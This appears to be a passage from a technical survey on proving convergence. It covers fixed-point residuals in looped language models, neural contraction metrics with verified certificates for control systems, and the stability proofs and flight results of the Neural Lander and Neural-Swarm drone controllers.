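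They also report that in a model with 60 million parameters, the solver met the residual test within the step limit for 99.7 percent of validation tokens. Starting from zero instead of the proposal reduced this to 71.3 percent. Giving the block the proposal only at the start, rather than at every step, reduced it to 12.4 percent.

A solver's success is weaker evidence of contraction than it seems, because the solver can find fixed points that plain repetition of the block moves away from. It uses Anderson acceleration, which combines several earlier states to estimate the fixed point. When the state is a single number, the version that keeps one earlier state is the secant method. If started close enough to 0, the secant method converges to the fixed point of $\tfrac12h-2\tanh h$ at 0, although repeating the map moves the state away from 0.

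Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad argue that training keeps the block contracting. The exact gradient contains the inverse of $I-J$, where $J$ is the block's Jacobian at the fixed point, and this inverse grows without limit as an eigenvalue of $J$ approaches 1. The argument doesn't fit their language models well, because they trained these with an approximation that replaces the inverse with the identity matrix. Even in the exact gradient, the inverse doesn't grow this way near $-1$, so it wouldn't stop an eigenvalue from passing $-1$ and reaching $-1.5$.

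The trained models gain little from the loop, since most of their quality is already present in the first proposal and accuracy peaks after one step of refinement. Good performance is therefore weak evidence of what the block would do from a distant start. Movahedi and colleagues also tried to reproduce the 91.4 percent that the 27-million-parameter version reportedly scored on the hard Sudoku puzzles, but got 71.4 percent.

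### Token by token in Huginn

Huginn, a looped language model that Jonas Geiping and colleagues presented in 2025, starts from a random state and is trained with a random number of loop steps. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much each token's vector changes from one step to the next. They call a token converged once its relative change stays below 2 percent for the rest of the run.

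Tokens in the same text converged after different numbers of steps. Later tokens sometimes converged before earlier ones, and position correlated only weakly with convergence time (rank correlation 0.14). A single residual for the whole sequence can therefore be small while a few tokens are still changing, especially if it averages over tokens.

If a looped model's states converge, it should also be able to generate text with less stored data. A transformer stores data about every earlier token for its attention layers, and a looped model ordinarily stores a separate set for each step. Once the states have converged, the set from the last step should work for every step. Huang and colleagues cite results from Kristian Schwethelm and colleagues (2026) in which using only that set barely changed Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The same change made accuracy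 collapse in Ouro, a looped model whose states do not approach fixed points.

The way a model is trained greatly affects how much extra steps harm its predictions. Huang and colleagues trained models with exactly five steps and then ran them for 64. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by more than 25 percent when training had computed gradients through all five steps, but by at most 2 percent when it had used only the last two. These tests are more relevant to practical use than a residual is, because they measure the harm from extra steps. However, the results are averages over particular texts, with one training run per configuration.

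By a theorem in the same paper, the last set of stored data can replace the others without changing the limit if the earlier tokens converge and the current token's update is a contraction. Huang and colleagues assume the contraction and do not derive it from the weights.

### What a small residual proves

Suppose a program stops at a state $z$ with residual $r=\|z-G(z)\|$, this time not divided by the size of the state. If $G$ has a Lipschitz constant $K<1$ on a region that contains $z$ and a fixed point $z^*$, the Banach error bound limits the error after one more step to $Kr/(1-K)$. The error at $z$ itself is at most $r$ larger, so

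$$\|z-z^*\|\le\frac{r}{1-K}.$$

FPRM's stopping rule uses a residual of one tenth of the state's size. At that residual, the error is at most 20 percent of the state's size if $K=0.5$, but it can be as large as the state if $K=0.9$.

Without a value for $K$, a small residual shows only that one more step would change little. For example, a loop that rotates a vector in the plane by one degree per step changes it by 1.7 percent of its length each time, so it would pass Huginn's 2 percent test at every step. Yet after 180 steps the vector points the opposite way, and it never gets closer to the only fixed point, zero. A map may also have no fixed point even though its steps shrink towards zero, as with $x+1/x$.

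The spectral radius cannot replace $K$ in the formula. For example, the loop that multiplies by the shear matrix $S$ has its fixed point at zero. One step takes the state $(5,\,0.1)$ to $(5,\,0.09)$, so the residual is 0.01. If we used the spectral radius, 0.9, as $K$, the formula would give an error of at most 0.1, but the state is about 5 away from the fixed point.

A norm that suits the matrix fixes this. In the norm $\max(|x_1|, 100|x_2|)$, the shear is a contraction with $K=0.9+5/100=0.95$. The residual is 1, the formula bounds the error by 20, and the actual error is 10. However, the tolerance must also be in this norm, where a change of 0.01 in the second coordinate counts as much as a change of 1 in the first.

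For a transformer, a residual could become part of a certificate even if nobody knew beforehand that a fixed point existed. It would be enough to prove that $G$ has a constant $K<1$ on the ball of radius $r/(1-K)$ around the final state $z$. Any point $y$ in that ball then satisfies

$$\|G(y)-z\|\le\|G(y)-G(z)\|+\|G(z)-z\|\le\frac{Kr}{1-K}+r=\frac{r}{1-K},$$

so $G$ maps the ball into itself, and the Banach theorem gives exactly one fixed point inside. The program would have to bound the Jacobian over the whole ball. The local attention bound of Yudin and colleagues holds only at a single input, so it would need extending. The norm is a further difficulty, because at Buehlmaier's fixed points with a scalar carry the Euclidean norm of the Jacobian is already above 1. He also tried bounds based on each token's own part of the Jacobian, and these exceeded 1 as well. He concludes that a certificate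 would need a norm fitted to the particular network.

The other option is to guarantee contraction by choosing FPRM's factor $\alpha$ small enough that $\alpha\lambda<1$ for a proved $\lambda$. With ordinary attention, the proved constants are so large that $\alpha$ would be close to zero. Each step would then start almost from the original input, and repeating the block would add almost nothing.

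## Learned contraction metrics for physical dynamics

Buehlmaier concluded that a convergence certificate for a looped transformer would need a norm fitted to that network. Control engineers face the same problem with robots, aircraft and power grids. The state $x$ of such a system is a list of numbers, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and a differential equation $\dot x=f(x)$ gives the state's rate of change. In 1998 Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine showed how to prove that solutions of such an equation converge towards each other, using a measure of length that can vary from state to state.

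A Lyapunov function, the older tool, is a quantity like energy that keeps falling until the system comes to rest. Contraction concerns the distance between solutions, so the system doesn't need a resting point. According to *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, contraction also covers moving targets, such as the planned motion of a robot arm, without extra conditions.

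### The matrix inequality

Start two copies of the system a tiny displacement $v$ apart. The displacement changes at the rate $\dot v=A(x)v$, where $A$ is the Jacobian of $f$. A contraction metric gives each state $x$ a symmetric matrix $M(x)$ and measures the squared length of the displacement as $v^\top M(x)v$. This must stay between $a$ and $b$ times the squared Euclidean length, for some fixed positive $a$ and $b$. The system contracts at rate $\lambda$ if

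$$\dot M+A^\top M+MA+2\lambda M\preceq0,$$

which means that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue.

The first three terms come from differentiating $v^\top Mv$ over time. $\dot M$ is the change in the metric as the state moves, and $A^\top M+MA$ comes from the change in the displacement itself. The last term sets the required rate of decay. The squared length therefore falls at least as fast as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, and the length at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$. Converting back to Euclidean length adds a constant factor:

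$$\|v(t)\|\le\sqrt{b/a}\;e^{-\lambda t}\,\|v(0)\|.$$

Buehlmaier's shear matrix has a counterpart in continuous time. Let

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}-1&4\\0&-1\end{bmatrix}.$$

A displacement that starts at $(0,1)$ is $(4te^{-t},\,e^{-t})$ at time $t$. Its Euclidean length rises from 1 to 1.52 before it falls, so the system does not contract in the Euclidean norm. Now take the constant metric with 1 and 16 on the diagonal, which measures length as $\sqrt{v_1^2+16v_2^2}$. With $\lambda=\tfrac12$ the left side of the inequality is

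$$\begin{bmatrix}-1&4\\4&-16\end{bmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 0 and $-17$. The weighted length therefore falls from the start, and the Euclidean length never exceeds $4e^{-t/2}$ times its initial value.

In a nonlinear system $A$ depends on the state, and the metric may have to as well. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, uses the test system

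$$\dot x_1=-x_1,\qquad \dot x_2=-x_2+x_1^2.$$

In the coordinates $(x_1,\,x_2+x_1^2)$ every solution simply shrinks towards zero at rate 1. Measuring length in those coordinates gives the metric

$$M(x)=\begin{bmatrix}1+4x_1^2&2x_1\\2x_1&1\end{bmatrix},$$

and the system contracts in it at rate 1 everywhere. In the Euclidean metric it reaches a rate of 0.4 only where $|x_1|\le0.6$.

### Paths between distant states

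The exponential bound applies to infinitesimal displacements. We can extend it to two states far apart by connecting them with a path, letting every point on the path follow the differential equation, and integrating the bound along the path. This works only as long as the whole moving path stays in the region where the inequality has been verified.

The right-hand side of $\dot x=x-x^3$ has slope $1-3x^2$. The slope is at most $-0.92$ on the intervals from $-1.2$ to $-0.8$ and from 0.8 to 1.2, and solutions that start in either interval stay there. But the solutions starting at $-0.9$ and 0.9 move apart, because they converge to $-1$ and 1. Any path between them crosses zero, where the slope is 1.

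If the region is convex and no solution leaves it, a straight line between the two states meets the condition. A box often doesn't meet these requirements because solutions can leave it. In Preciado's test system, the solution that starts at the corner $(2,2)$ of the square $[-2,2]^2$ leaves through the top.

### A network proposes the metric

For most systems nobody can write down a suitable metric, so researchers train a network to propose one. The network takes the state $x$ and outputs the entries of a triangular matrix $L(x)$, which gives

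$$M(x)=\alpha I+L(x)^\top L(x).$$

This matrix is symmetric and has no eigenvalue below the chosen $\alpha>0$, whatever the weights are. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) uses a simpler form, the sum of the network's output matrix and its transpose. This sum is always symmetric, but it can give some vectors a negative squared length.

The training procedure samples states and computes the largest eigenvalue of the left side of the inequality at each one. The loss is positive wherever this eigenvalue exceeds a slightly negative target. A loss of zero therefore proves that the inequality holds at the sampled states, but the eigenvalue may still be positive elsewhere.

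The target guarantees the inequality only in a small area around each sample. Preciado began with 500 random states from the square and set a target of $-0.05$ for the eigenvalue divided by the trace of $M$ (the sum of its diagonal entries). For one metric that he later certified, this ratio had a Lipschitz bound of 19.7, so a margin of 0.05 guarantees the inequality only within 0.0025 of a sample. Discs of that radius around 500 states cover less than 0.1 percent of the square.

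### From grid points to every state

The same reasoning becomes a proof if the discs cover the whole region. Let $h(x)$ be the tested quantity, which must not be positive, and let $L_h$ be a proved Lipschitz bound on it. If every state lies within $\tau$ of a grid point, and $h\le-L_h\tau$ at every grid point, then $h\le0$ at every state. *Learning Certified Control using Contraction Metric* (2020) applied this rule to neural metrics and found that it usually requires a huge number of samples because the Lipschitz bound is conservative.

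The required number follows from the geometry of the grid. In a box of half-width $B$ with $n$ dimensions and $N$ grid points along each axis, $\tau=B\sqrt n/(N-1)$. Let the slack $s$ be the distance between zero and the highest value of $h$. A grid is certain to succeed if

$$N\ge1+\frac{B\sqrt n\,L_h}{s}.$$

With half-width 1, a Lipschitz bound of 50 and a slack of 0.1, a grid needs 709 points per axis in two dimensions, or about 500,000 in total, and 1,001 per axis in four dimensions, or about $10^{12}$ in total. Preciado made a similar extrapolation from the slack and Lipschitz bounds of his metrics and got $2.5\times10^5$ points in two dimensions and $4.1\times10^{17}$ in six. His extrapolation assumes that the ratio of slack to Lipschitz bound stays the same as the dimension grows, which he has not tested.

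The bound $L_h$ needs its own proof. When the metric and the dynamics are polynomials, Preciado divides the region into small boxes and adds up the absolute values of the polynomial terms in each. For neural metrics, he carries intervals through the network and its derivatives. All decisive comparisons use outward rounding, so a rounding error cannot turn a failure into a pass. The proof still relies on the verifier program being correct, which he tested but did not prove.

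Preciado's second verifier avoids the uniform grid by checking whole boxes. It bounds the matrix entries over each box and splits the box in two if the bounds do not show whether the inequality holds, so it uses small boxes only where the inequality is tight. On three metrics that had already passed the grid check, it needed between 47 and 121 boxes and at most 0.12 seconds per metric, compared with about 3 seconds for the grid check, although the two verifiers prove slightly different margins. On a three-dimensional test system, 11 of 20 training runs ended with a certificate, and the other nine reached the limit of 12,000 boxes.

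In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller and a metric together for a ten-state model of a four-rotor drone and verified them over a ten-dimensional region, in less than ten minutes of training. Their method checks a whole box by checking the $2^n$ corners of an interval matrix, or 1,024 corners in ten dimensions. The grid rule, with the constants from the example above, would need about $10^{32}$ points. But interval bounds loosen as a box grows, so the check succeeds only on boxes small enough for the bounds to stay below zero.

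### Training on the verifier's objections

Preciado's training procedure alternates between a learner and a verifier, an approach called counterexample-guided synthesis:

1. The learner trains a metric on the current set of sampled states.
2. The verifier checks the metric on the whole grid. If every point has the required margin, the procedure ends with a certificate.
3. Otherwise the verifier returns up to 60 of the worst grid points. The program adds them to the samples, together with five slightly shifted copies of each, and training resumes.

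Poor training can waste time but cannot produce a false certificate, because only a complete check produces a certificate. The runs on the test system used metrics built from simple polynomials and a grid with 2,001 points per axis. Of the 20 runs, 19 ended with a certificate, typically after two rounds of retraining.

Neural metrics were harder to certify. Preciado used a network with six hidden neurons and a grid with 8,001 points per axis (64 million in total), and certified 13 of 20 runs. Only one of those 13 metrics also passed on the grid with 2,001 points per axis.

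### Valid metrics that stay uncertified

The points that the verifier returns often satisfy the inequality but lack the margin that the grid requires, and so are not true counterexamples. With only 121 points per axis, a typical certified metric from this study would need a margin of about 0.2, but the training target was 0.05.

Suppose the tested quantity is $-0.1$ or lower at every state. The metric is then valid, and the training loss is zero. The verifier rejects the metric for lack of margin, but the points it returns already meet the training target, so retraining on them changes nothing. On the coarse grid, 19 of 20 runs stalled this way.

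On the coarse grid, training for 1.3 times the margin last needed for verification made the problem worse, and all 20 runs diverged. Pushing the values lower made the metric vary more steeply, which raised the Lipschitz bound and therefore the margin needed in the next round. In one run the bound grew by a factor of 9.9 million.

A learner can also make the eigenvalues in the inequality more negative without improving the metric. Multiplying $M$ by 10 turns an eigenvalue of $-0.02$ into $-0.2$, but it also multiplies the Lipschitz bound by 10, so the metric is no closer to passing. Dividing by the trace of $M$ prevents this. In a matched comparison on the fine grid, however, the test with a fixed target and no division by the trace certified all 20 runs, while the version with both remedies certified 19. Preciado concludes that the remedies address real mechanisms of failure but gave no advantage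 in these tests.

When a metric is rejected, it is often better to check it again on a finer grid than to change it. One of the metrics failed on four grids and then passed, unchanged, on a fifth with 1,921 points per axis, so the earlier rejections were not evidence against it.

### Constant metrics and a power-grid model

Preciado also checked whether his examples needed a learned metric at all. For the polynomial test system, the constant metric with 12 and 1 on the diagonal satisfies the inequality on the whole square at the requested rate of 0.4. The left side is

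$$\begin{bmatrix}-14.4&2x_1\\2x_1&-1.2\end{bmatrix},$$

and its determinant, $17.28-4x_1^2$, is at least 1.28 on the square. With negative diagonal entries and a positive determinant, both eigenvalues are negative. This metric also gives a better guarantee than the learned ones. Its factor $\sqrt{b/a}$ is about 3.5, while the certified polynomial metrics had factors between 5.0 and 9.3.

His more realistic example is a published model of two connected generators. Let $\delta$ be the deviation of the angle between their rotors from its steady value, and $\omega$ the speed at which that angle changes. Then

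$$\dot\delta=\omega,\qquad \dot\omega=-\tfrac12\omega-\big(\sin(\delta+\pi/3)-\sin(\pi/3)\big).$$

Preciado required a contraction rate of 0.05 on three square boxes and trained small neural metrics in three ways, with 20 runs each. The first used the counterexample loop. The second used the same loss but kept the initial samples throughout. The third also kept its samples fixed, but used a loss adapted from earlier work by Maxwell Fitzsimmons and Jun Liu. The last column of the table is for a constant metric that he chose by hand afterwards.

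| Half-width of the box | Counterexample loop | Same loss, fixed samples | Adapted loss | Constant metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | certified |
| 0.50 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | fails |
| 0.75 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | fails |

The counterexamples did not change these counts. When Preciado later gave the verifier eight times as many boxes, without retraining, two metrics from the counterexample loop passed at half-width 0.50. The original budget had been too small to verify these two valid metrics, but two out of 20 is weak evidence that the loop trains better.

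The constant metric works as well as the neural ones on the smallest box, but no constant metric can work on the largest. When $M$ is constant, the inequality requires every eigenvalue of $A$ to have real part at most $-\lambda$. But once $\delta$ exceeds $\pi/6$, about 0.52, the restoring force weakens as the angle grows, and $A$ has a positive eigenvalue. A metric for the largest box would have to vary with the state, and none of the learners produced one that passed.

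Solutions can leave these boxes too, so Preciado used the system's energy to find a region inside each box that solutions never leave. In the smallest box, this region includes speeds up to about 0.15 instead of 0.25. Every solution that starts there converges to the steady state at the certified rate.

### Discrete steps and a neural controller

Many controllers are ReLU networks, which have creases where the Jacobian does not exist. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, avoid the Jacobian by comparing two nearby states before and after one time step. If $f$ now stands for the whole step, their condition is

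$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|_{M(f(x))}\le\rho\,\|x-y\|_{M(x)},\qquad \|v\|_M=\sqrt{v^\top Mv},$$

for some $\rho<1$ and all $y$ within a small distance of $x$. The system must stay in the region under study, which they ensure with a Lyapunov function. They measure the distance between two states along paths inside that region, so the problem of paths leaving it does not arise.

They use a fast gradient search to find counterexamples for training, and α,β-CROWN, a neural network verifier, for the proof. The verifier computes linear upper and lower bounds on a function and splits the region where those bounds are too loose. All four test systems have two state variables, but the proof has to cover both the state and the displacement, so it has four dimensions. The table gives the share of the region of attraction (the part that the Lyapunov function certifies) on which each kind of metric passed.

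| System | Neural metric | Constant metric | Verification time, neural metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator, time-reversed | 100% | 33.7% | 109 seconds |
| Polynomial system | 92.8% | 13.8% | 290 seconds |
| Two-machine power system | 100% | 31.3% | 62 seconds |
| Inverted pendulum with a neural controller | 88.6% | none | 5.8 hours |

The constant metrics come from quadratic Lyapunov functions, and Li and colleagues did not optimise them for contraction, so better ones might narrow the gap. Adding a neural controller raised the time for the pendulum from minutes to hours, even though the system has only two state variables.

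The verifier proves an inequality by finding a positive lower bound on the difference between its two sides. When the two states coincide, both sides are zero, so no such bound exists. Li and colleagues do not explain how they treat very small displacements, although contraction depends on them.

The power system has the same equation as Preciado's generators, but the results are hard to compare. Li and colleagues certified a region that solutions never leave, while Preciado's boxes include corners from which solutions escape. In addition, Li and colleagues' certificate is for an approximation that advances the equation in steps of 0.05, and extending it to the continuous system would require a bound on the approximation error.

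### From the fitted model to the real system

Every certificate so far applies to the model $\dot x=f(x)$, but a real machine follows $\dot x=f(x)+d(x)$, where $d$ is the model's error. *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics* (2023) notes that most neural methods assume precise knowledge of the dynamics and can perform worse when the model is uncertain.

A small error can destroy contraction. Suppose the model is $\dot x=-x$, which contracts at rate 1, and the real system is

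$$\dot x=-x+0.02\sin(100x).$$

The model's error never exceeds 0.02, but the slope of the real system at zero is $-1+2=1$, so solutions near zero move apart. Those that start above zero settle at about 0.019, and those that start below settle at about $-0.019$.

A bound on the size of the error still limits how far the real solution can be from the intended one. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* treats learning error as a disturbance and shows that this limit is eventually proportional to the error. In the example, every real solution ends up within 0.02 of the model's resting point. That may be enough for an engineer, but it does not mean that the real solutions converge to each other.

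For the real system to contract, the error must also have a small Jacobian. Suppose that the largest eigenvalue in the model's inequality is at most $-\eta$ throughout the region. Let $\delta_0$ bound the size of the error there and $\delta_1$ the norm of its Jacobian. Preciado proves that the same metric works for the real system if

$$\eta>\mu_1\delta_0+2b\,\delta_1,$$

where $\mu_1$ bounds how fast the metric varies from state to state. The first term is there because the error changes the direction in which the state moves through the metric. It disappears when the metric is constant. The second is there because the error changes how displacements grow. In the example, $\delta_1=2$ and $b=1$, so the right side is 4, while the model's margin cannot exceed 2.

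Preciado tested the transfer on his polynomial system by fitting a model to 300 points from simulated trajectories. The target values were slopes estimated from points a short time apart, and these estimates had a systematic error that the fitted polynomial could reproduce exactly. The model therefore matched its targets to within about $3\times10^{-15}$, but its true error was up to $5\times10^{-4}$, with a Jacobian error of up to $4.7\times10^{-4}$.

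The metric had a margin of 0.005. The size of the error used up about 12 percent of that margin and the Jacobian error about 83 percent, leaving about 5 percent, so the certificate carried over. Preciado could compute both error bounds only because he knew the true equation.

For a real machine, finite data alone cannot establish either bound. In the sine example, measurements at every multiple of $\pi/100$ would show no error. An engineer has to add an assumption about what happens between the measurements, such as a physical law that limits how sharply the forces can vary. Bounding the two Jacobians separately is valid but rarely enough. If the model's Jacobian and the machine's each have a norm of at most 3, the norm of their difference could be as large as 6, while Preciado's metric would tolerate less than 0.0006.

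### Certificates learned from trajectories

In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) learn a contraction metric without a model of the dynamics. They record trajectories from random starting states and train the metric to satisfy the contraction condition along them. Because the Jacobian is unknown, they run pairs of trajectories from almost identical starting states and observe how the small displacement between them changes.

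Their theorem bounds the probability that the metric fails on a new trajectory from the same distribution of starting points. The bound is roughly proportional to $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of parameters in the metric and $n$ is the number of trajectories. The theorem assumes that training found a metric that holds with some margin on every recorded trajectory.

A contraction metric was learned from 4,000 trajectories of a system with six state variables. In a typical trial, tests on fresh trajectories showed with 99 percent confidence that at most 5.9 percent of trajectories would violate the contraction condition. Each test checks the condition along only one displacement, while the full matrix inequality covers every direction. The learned metric seldom satisfied the full inequality at the target contraction rate, but at 99 percent of that rate, the upper bound on the share of failures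 was 5.4 percent.

The method also works on systems whose equations are too complicated to analyse. Boffi and colleagues applied it to a simulated four-legged robot recovering from a push, but learned a Lyapunov function instead of a metric. With 50,000 trajectories, the upper bound on the failure rate was 1.1 percent in a typical trial. As with the sample counts for CLEVER, these bounds hold only for starting states drawn from the tested distribution.

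Boffi and colleagues also turn their probabilities into statements about every state in a region. For a Lyapunov function, the condition then holds everywhere in the region except possibly in a ball around the resting point, and more data shrink the ball. With $p$ state variables, halving the ball's radius takes about $2^{2p}$ times as many trajectories, or 4,096 times as many for six variables. The corresponding theorem for metrics assumes that the real system contracts in some unknown metric. It can therefore show where a learned metric is valid for a contracting system, but it cannot prove from the trajectories that the system contracts.

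## A drone that lands with a learned model of its aerodynamics

A quadrotor close to the ground gets extra lift from the air its rotors push down. A controller that ignores this ground effect commands too much thrust, and the drone floats above its landing spot. In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the extra force so that the controller can subtract it. They also proved a limit on the drone's tracking error that depends on the network's Lipschitz constant. They flew the drone too, so each of the proof's assumptions can be compared with their measurements.

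### Training under a fixed bound

An expert pilot flew the drone for about 350 seconds, mostly at heights between 5 centimetres and 1.5 metres. Shi and colleagues estimated the aerodynamic force at each moment by subtracting gravity and the rotors' nominal thrust from the total force implied by the measured motion. They then trained a ReLU network with four hidden layers to predict this force from twelve numbers that describe the drone's height, velocity, attitude and motor command.

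Spectral normalisation keeps the network's constant below a chosen $\gamma$ by rescaling every weight matrix during training:

$$\bar W=\gamma^{1/(L+1)}\,\frac{W}{\|W\|}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $\|W\|$ is the spectral norm. Neural Lander has five matrices, so with $\gamma=32$ each would have norm 2, and the product of the norms would be 32.

This bound covers all twelve inputs together. The control analysis requires only $L_a$, the Lipschitz constant with respect to the motor command when the other inputs stay fixed, and $L_a$ is at most $\gamma$.

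### A command that depends on itself

The predicted force depends on the motor command, since faster rotors push more air. But the controller needs the prediction to choose the command. The command $u$, a list of the four squared motor speeds, therefore has to solve

$$B_0u=\begin{bmatrix}\big(\bar f_d-\hat f_a(\zeta,u)\big)\cdot\hat k\\ \tau_d\end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrix $B_0$ converts squared motor speeds into total thrust and three torques. The vector $\bar f_d$ is the force the drone would need without aerodynamic disturbance, $\hat f_a$ is the network's prediction, and $\zeta$ represents the network's other inputs. The thrust direction is $\hat k$, and $\tau_d$ is the vector of desired torques.

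Neural Lander puts the previous command into the right-hand side and solves for the new one, once per control step. A change in the old command alters the prediction by at most $L_a$ times its length, and $B_0^{-1}$ stretches the result by at most its spectral norm. If the drone's state stays fixed, the update is therefore a contraction when

$$\|B_0^{-1}\|\,L_a<1.$$

Shi and colleagues do not report $\gamma$, $L_a$ or $\|B_0^{-1}\|$, so the numbers here are invented, apart from the drone's mass and weight. Their 1.47-kilogram drone weighs 14.4 newtons. If each motor's command is expressed as the thrust it produces, and the network predicts extra lift equal to 20 percent of the total thrust $T$, the drone needs $T=14.4-0.2T$ to hover. Starting with $T=14.4$ and repeatedly substituting the result into the right-hand side gives total commands of 11.52, 12.10 and 11.98, which converge to 12.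 If the network predicted 120 percent instead, successive commands would get further apart at every step.

The published condition can fail in the case that converges. Raising each motor by half a newton changes the command by a vector of length 1, the thrust by 2 newtons and the prediction by 0.4, so $L_a=0.4$. The value of $\|B_0^{-1}\|$ depends on the direction in which $B_0$ stretches least, which here is yaw. If each newton of thrust produces 0.02 newton-metres of yaw torque, a command change of length 1 that only turns the drone produces 0.04 newton-metres. Then $\|B_0^{-1}\|=1/0.04=25$, the product is 10, and the condition fails, although the actual update has a constant of 0.2.

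The published condition is too strict here because it allows for changes in the torque request, while the prediction changes only the thrust request. The condition also depends on the units. With torques in newton-centimetres and arms of ordinary length, $\|B_0^{-1}\|$ is 0.5 and the same drone passes with a product of 0.2. Using only the thrust column of $B_0^{-1}$ gives the condition $L_a<2c_T$, where $c_T$ is the thrust per unit of squared motor speed. This condition does not depend on the torque units.

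Motor limits are a separate problem. The lemma restricts commands to a feasible set but does not show that the update stays in that set, as the Banach theorem requires. Spectral normalisation gives a global bound, so the equation still has exactly one solution, but that solution could require more thrust than the motors can deliver.

### Damping the one-step delay

The prediction always uses the previous command, so it is one step late. The stability proof has to show that the delay cannot push the drone off course faster than the controller corrects it. It works with the quantity

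$$s=\dot{\tilde p}+\Lambda\tilde p,$$

where $\tilde p$ is the position error and $\Lambda$ is a matrix of gains. If $s$ stays small, the position error becomes small too. Substituting the control law into the equation of motion gives

$$m\dot s=-K_vs+\big[\hat f_a(\zeta,u_k)-\hat f_a(\zeta,u_{k-1})\big]+\epsilon.$$

The first term is the controller's damping, the bracket is the effect of the delay, and $\epsilon$ is the network's prediction error. The bracket is at most $L_a$ times the change in the command. Shi and colleagues assume that this change is at most $\rho\|s\|$ for a small $\rho$. The delay then cancels at most $L_a\rho$ of the damping. If $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K_v$, $\lambda_\Lambda$ that of $\Lambda$, and $\epsilon_m$ a limit on the prediction error, the theorem requires

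$$\lambda>L_a\rho$$

and limits the eventual position error to

$$\frac{\epsilon_m}{\lambda_\Lambda(\lambda-L_a\rho)}.$$

In the invented example, suppose $\lambda=5$, $\rho=2.5$ and $\lambda_\Lambda=2$ in units of newtons, metres and seconds, and the prediction is wrong by at most 0.4 newtons. With $L_a=0.4$, the delay cancels 1 of the 5 units of damping, and the position error falls to at most 5 centimetres. With $L_a=2$, the delay could cancel all 5 units, and the theorem gives no limit on the position error.

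The assumption about command changes cannot hold exactly for most flights. When $s$ is zero, it requires the command to stay constant, but a drone that follows an accelerating path perfectly usually needs changing thrust. To justify the assumption, Shi and colleagues point out that the attitude and motor controllers run much faster than the position controller. They conclude that command changes settle below a small constant, which is slightly different from what the assumption requires.

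Such a constant, $c_0$, is enough for a similar theorem. The position error is eventually at most $(\epsilon_m+L_ac_0)/(\lambda_\Lambda\lambda)$, and the condition $\lambda>L_a\rho$ is no longer needed. With $c_0=0.5$, the error bound in the example is 6 centimetres.

### What the proof takes as given

| Requirement | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Network constant at most $\gamma$ | proved | spectral normalisation, in exact arithmetic |
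| Contracting command update | proved under a condition | no numbers reported for the condition |
| Bounded reference path | chosen | the operator sets the path |
| Prediction error at most $\epsilon_m$ | assumed | experience that networks generalise to similar data |
| Small changes in the command | assumed | argument from the speeds of the control loops |
| Known mass and thrust constant | measured | weighing and a bench test |
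| Accurate attitude control | assumed | existing controllers with their own proofs |
| Bounded aerodynamic torques | assumed | gentle landing and take-off manoeuvres |
| Motors that deliver the commanded thrust | assumed | fast motor control |
| Known position and velocity | measured | 17 cameras, with no noise term in the proof |

The error limit $\epsilon_m$ matters most, because the guaranteed position error is proportional to it. It has to hold throughout the region in which the drone flies, including states the pilot never visited. A proof would need Lipschitz constants for both the learned model and the true force. Spectral normalisation keeps the model's constant to at most $\gamma$, but nobody measured or proved a value for the true force's constant, $L_f$. If $L_f$ were known, the prediction error at a distance $r$ from a recorded state could exceed the recorded error by at most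 $(\gamma+L_f)r$.

Shi and colleagues measured the thrust constant on a test bench and chose its value at 2,000 revolutions per minute, although it varies with speed. They used the same value to compute the training data, so the network learned to correct part of the resulting error. The network cannot correct changes that occur after training.

### Landing with and without the network

Shi and colleagues compared Neural Lander with the same kind of controller without a force prediction. They recorded ten trajectories in which the drone had to rise to one metre and land. The controller without the prediction ended about 13 centimetres above the ground, while Neural Lander reached the ground and reduced sideways drift by up to 90 percent.

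In a harder test, the drone flew an ellipse close to a table and partly over its edge, where the ground effect changes abruptly. A new network, trained on new data, also took the horizontal position as an input. The height error fell from 15.3 to 2.7 centimetres. $L_f$ is hard to bound in cases like this, because the true force near the edge may change faster than a smooth network can follow.

They also trained networks without spectral normalisation, and report that these could produce unexpected commands and crash the drone. They don't say how many flights they made or how many crashed, so we cannot estimate a crash rate. The normalised network's maps of predicted force were much smoother at descent speeds of 1 to 2 metres per second, which the training data did not cover. This suggests that normalisation improved the model itself, so the crashes may not have been caused by a failure of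 the contraction condition.

### Neural-Swarm: the self-reference removed

Drones that fly close together disturb each other too, mainly when one passes through the air that another pushes down. In *Neural-Swarm*, Shi, Hönig and colleagues (2020) gave their network only the relative positions and velocities of neighbouring drones. Because the motor command is no longer an input, the controller does not have to solve a fixed-point equation and needs no contraction condition.

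The Lipschitz constant also disappears from the error limit. The controller corrects constant errors by itself, so the limit depends on $d_m$, a bound on how fast the prediction error changes. A small Lipschitz constant for the network can help to bound $d_m$, but this again requires a bound on how fast the true force changes.

In one case, the learned model made flight worse. In each test, 34-gram drones swapped sides six times, passing above one another. The table gives the largest height error in centimetres.

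| Network | Two drones | Three drones | Four drones | Five drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 13.9 | 20.9 | 31.4 |
| Trained on two drones | 2.7 | 15.0 | 29.4 | not reported |
| Trained on four drones | 2.4 | 6.1 | 10.2 | 15.0 |

The network trained on two drones made flights with three or four drones worse, even though it was spectrally normalised. Spectral normalisation bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the prediction changes with the input but does not limit the prediction's error.

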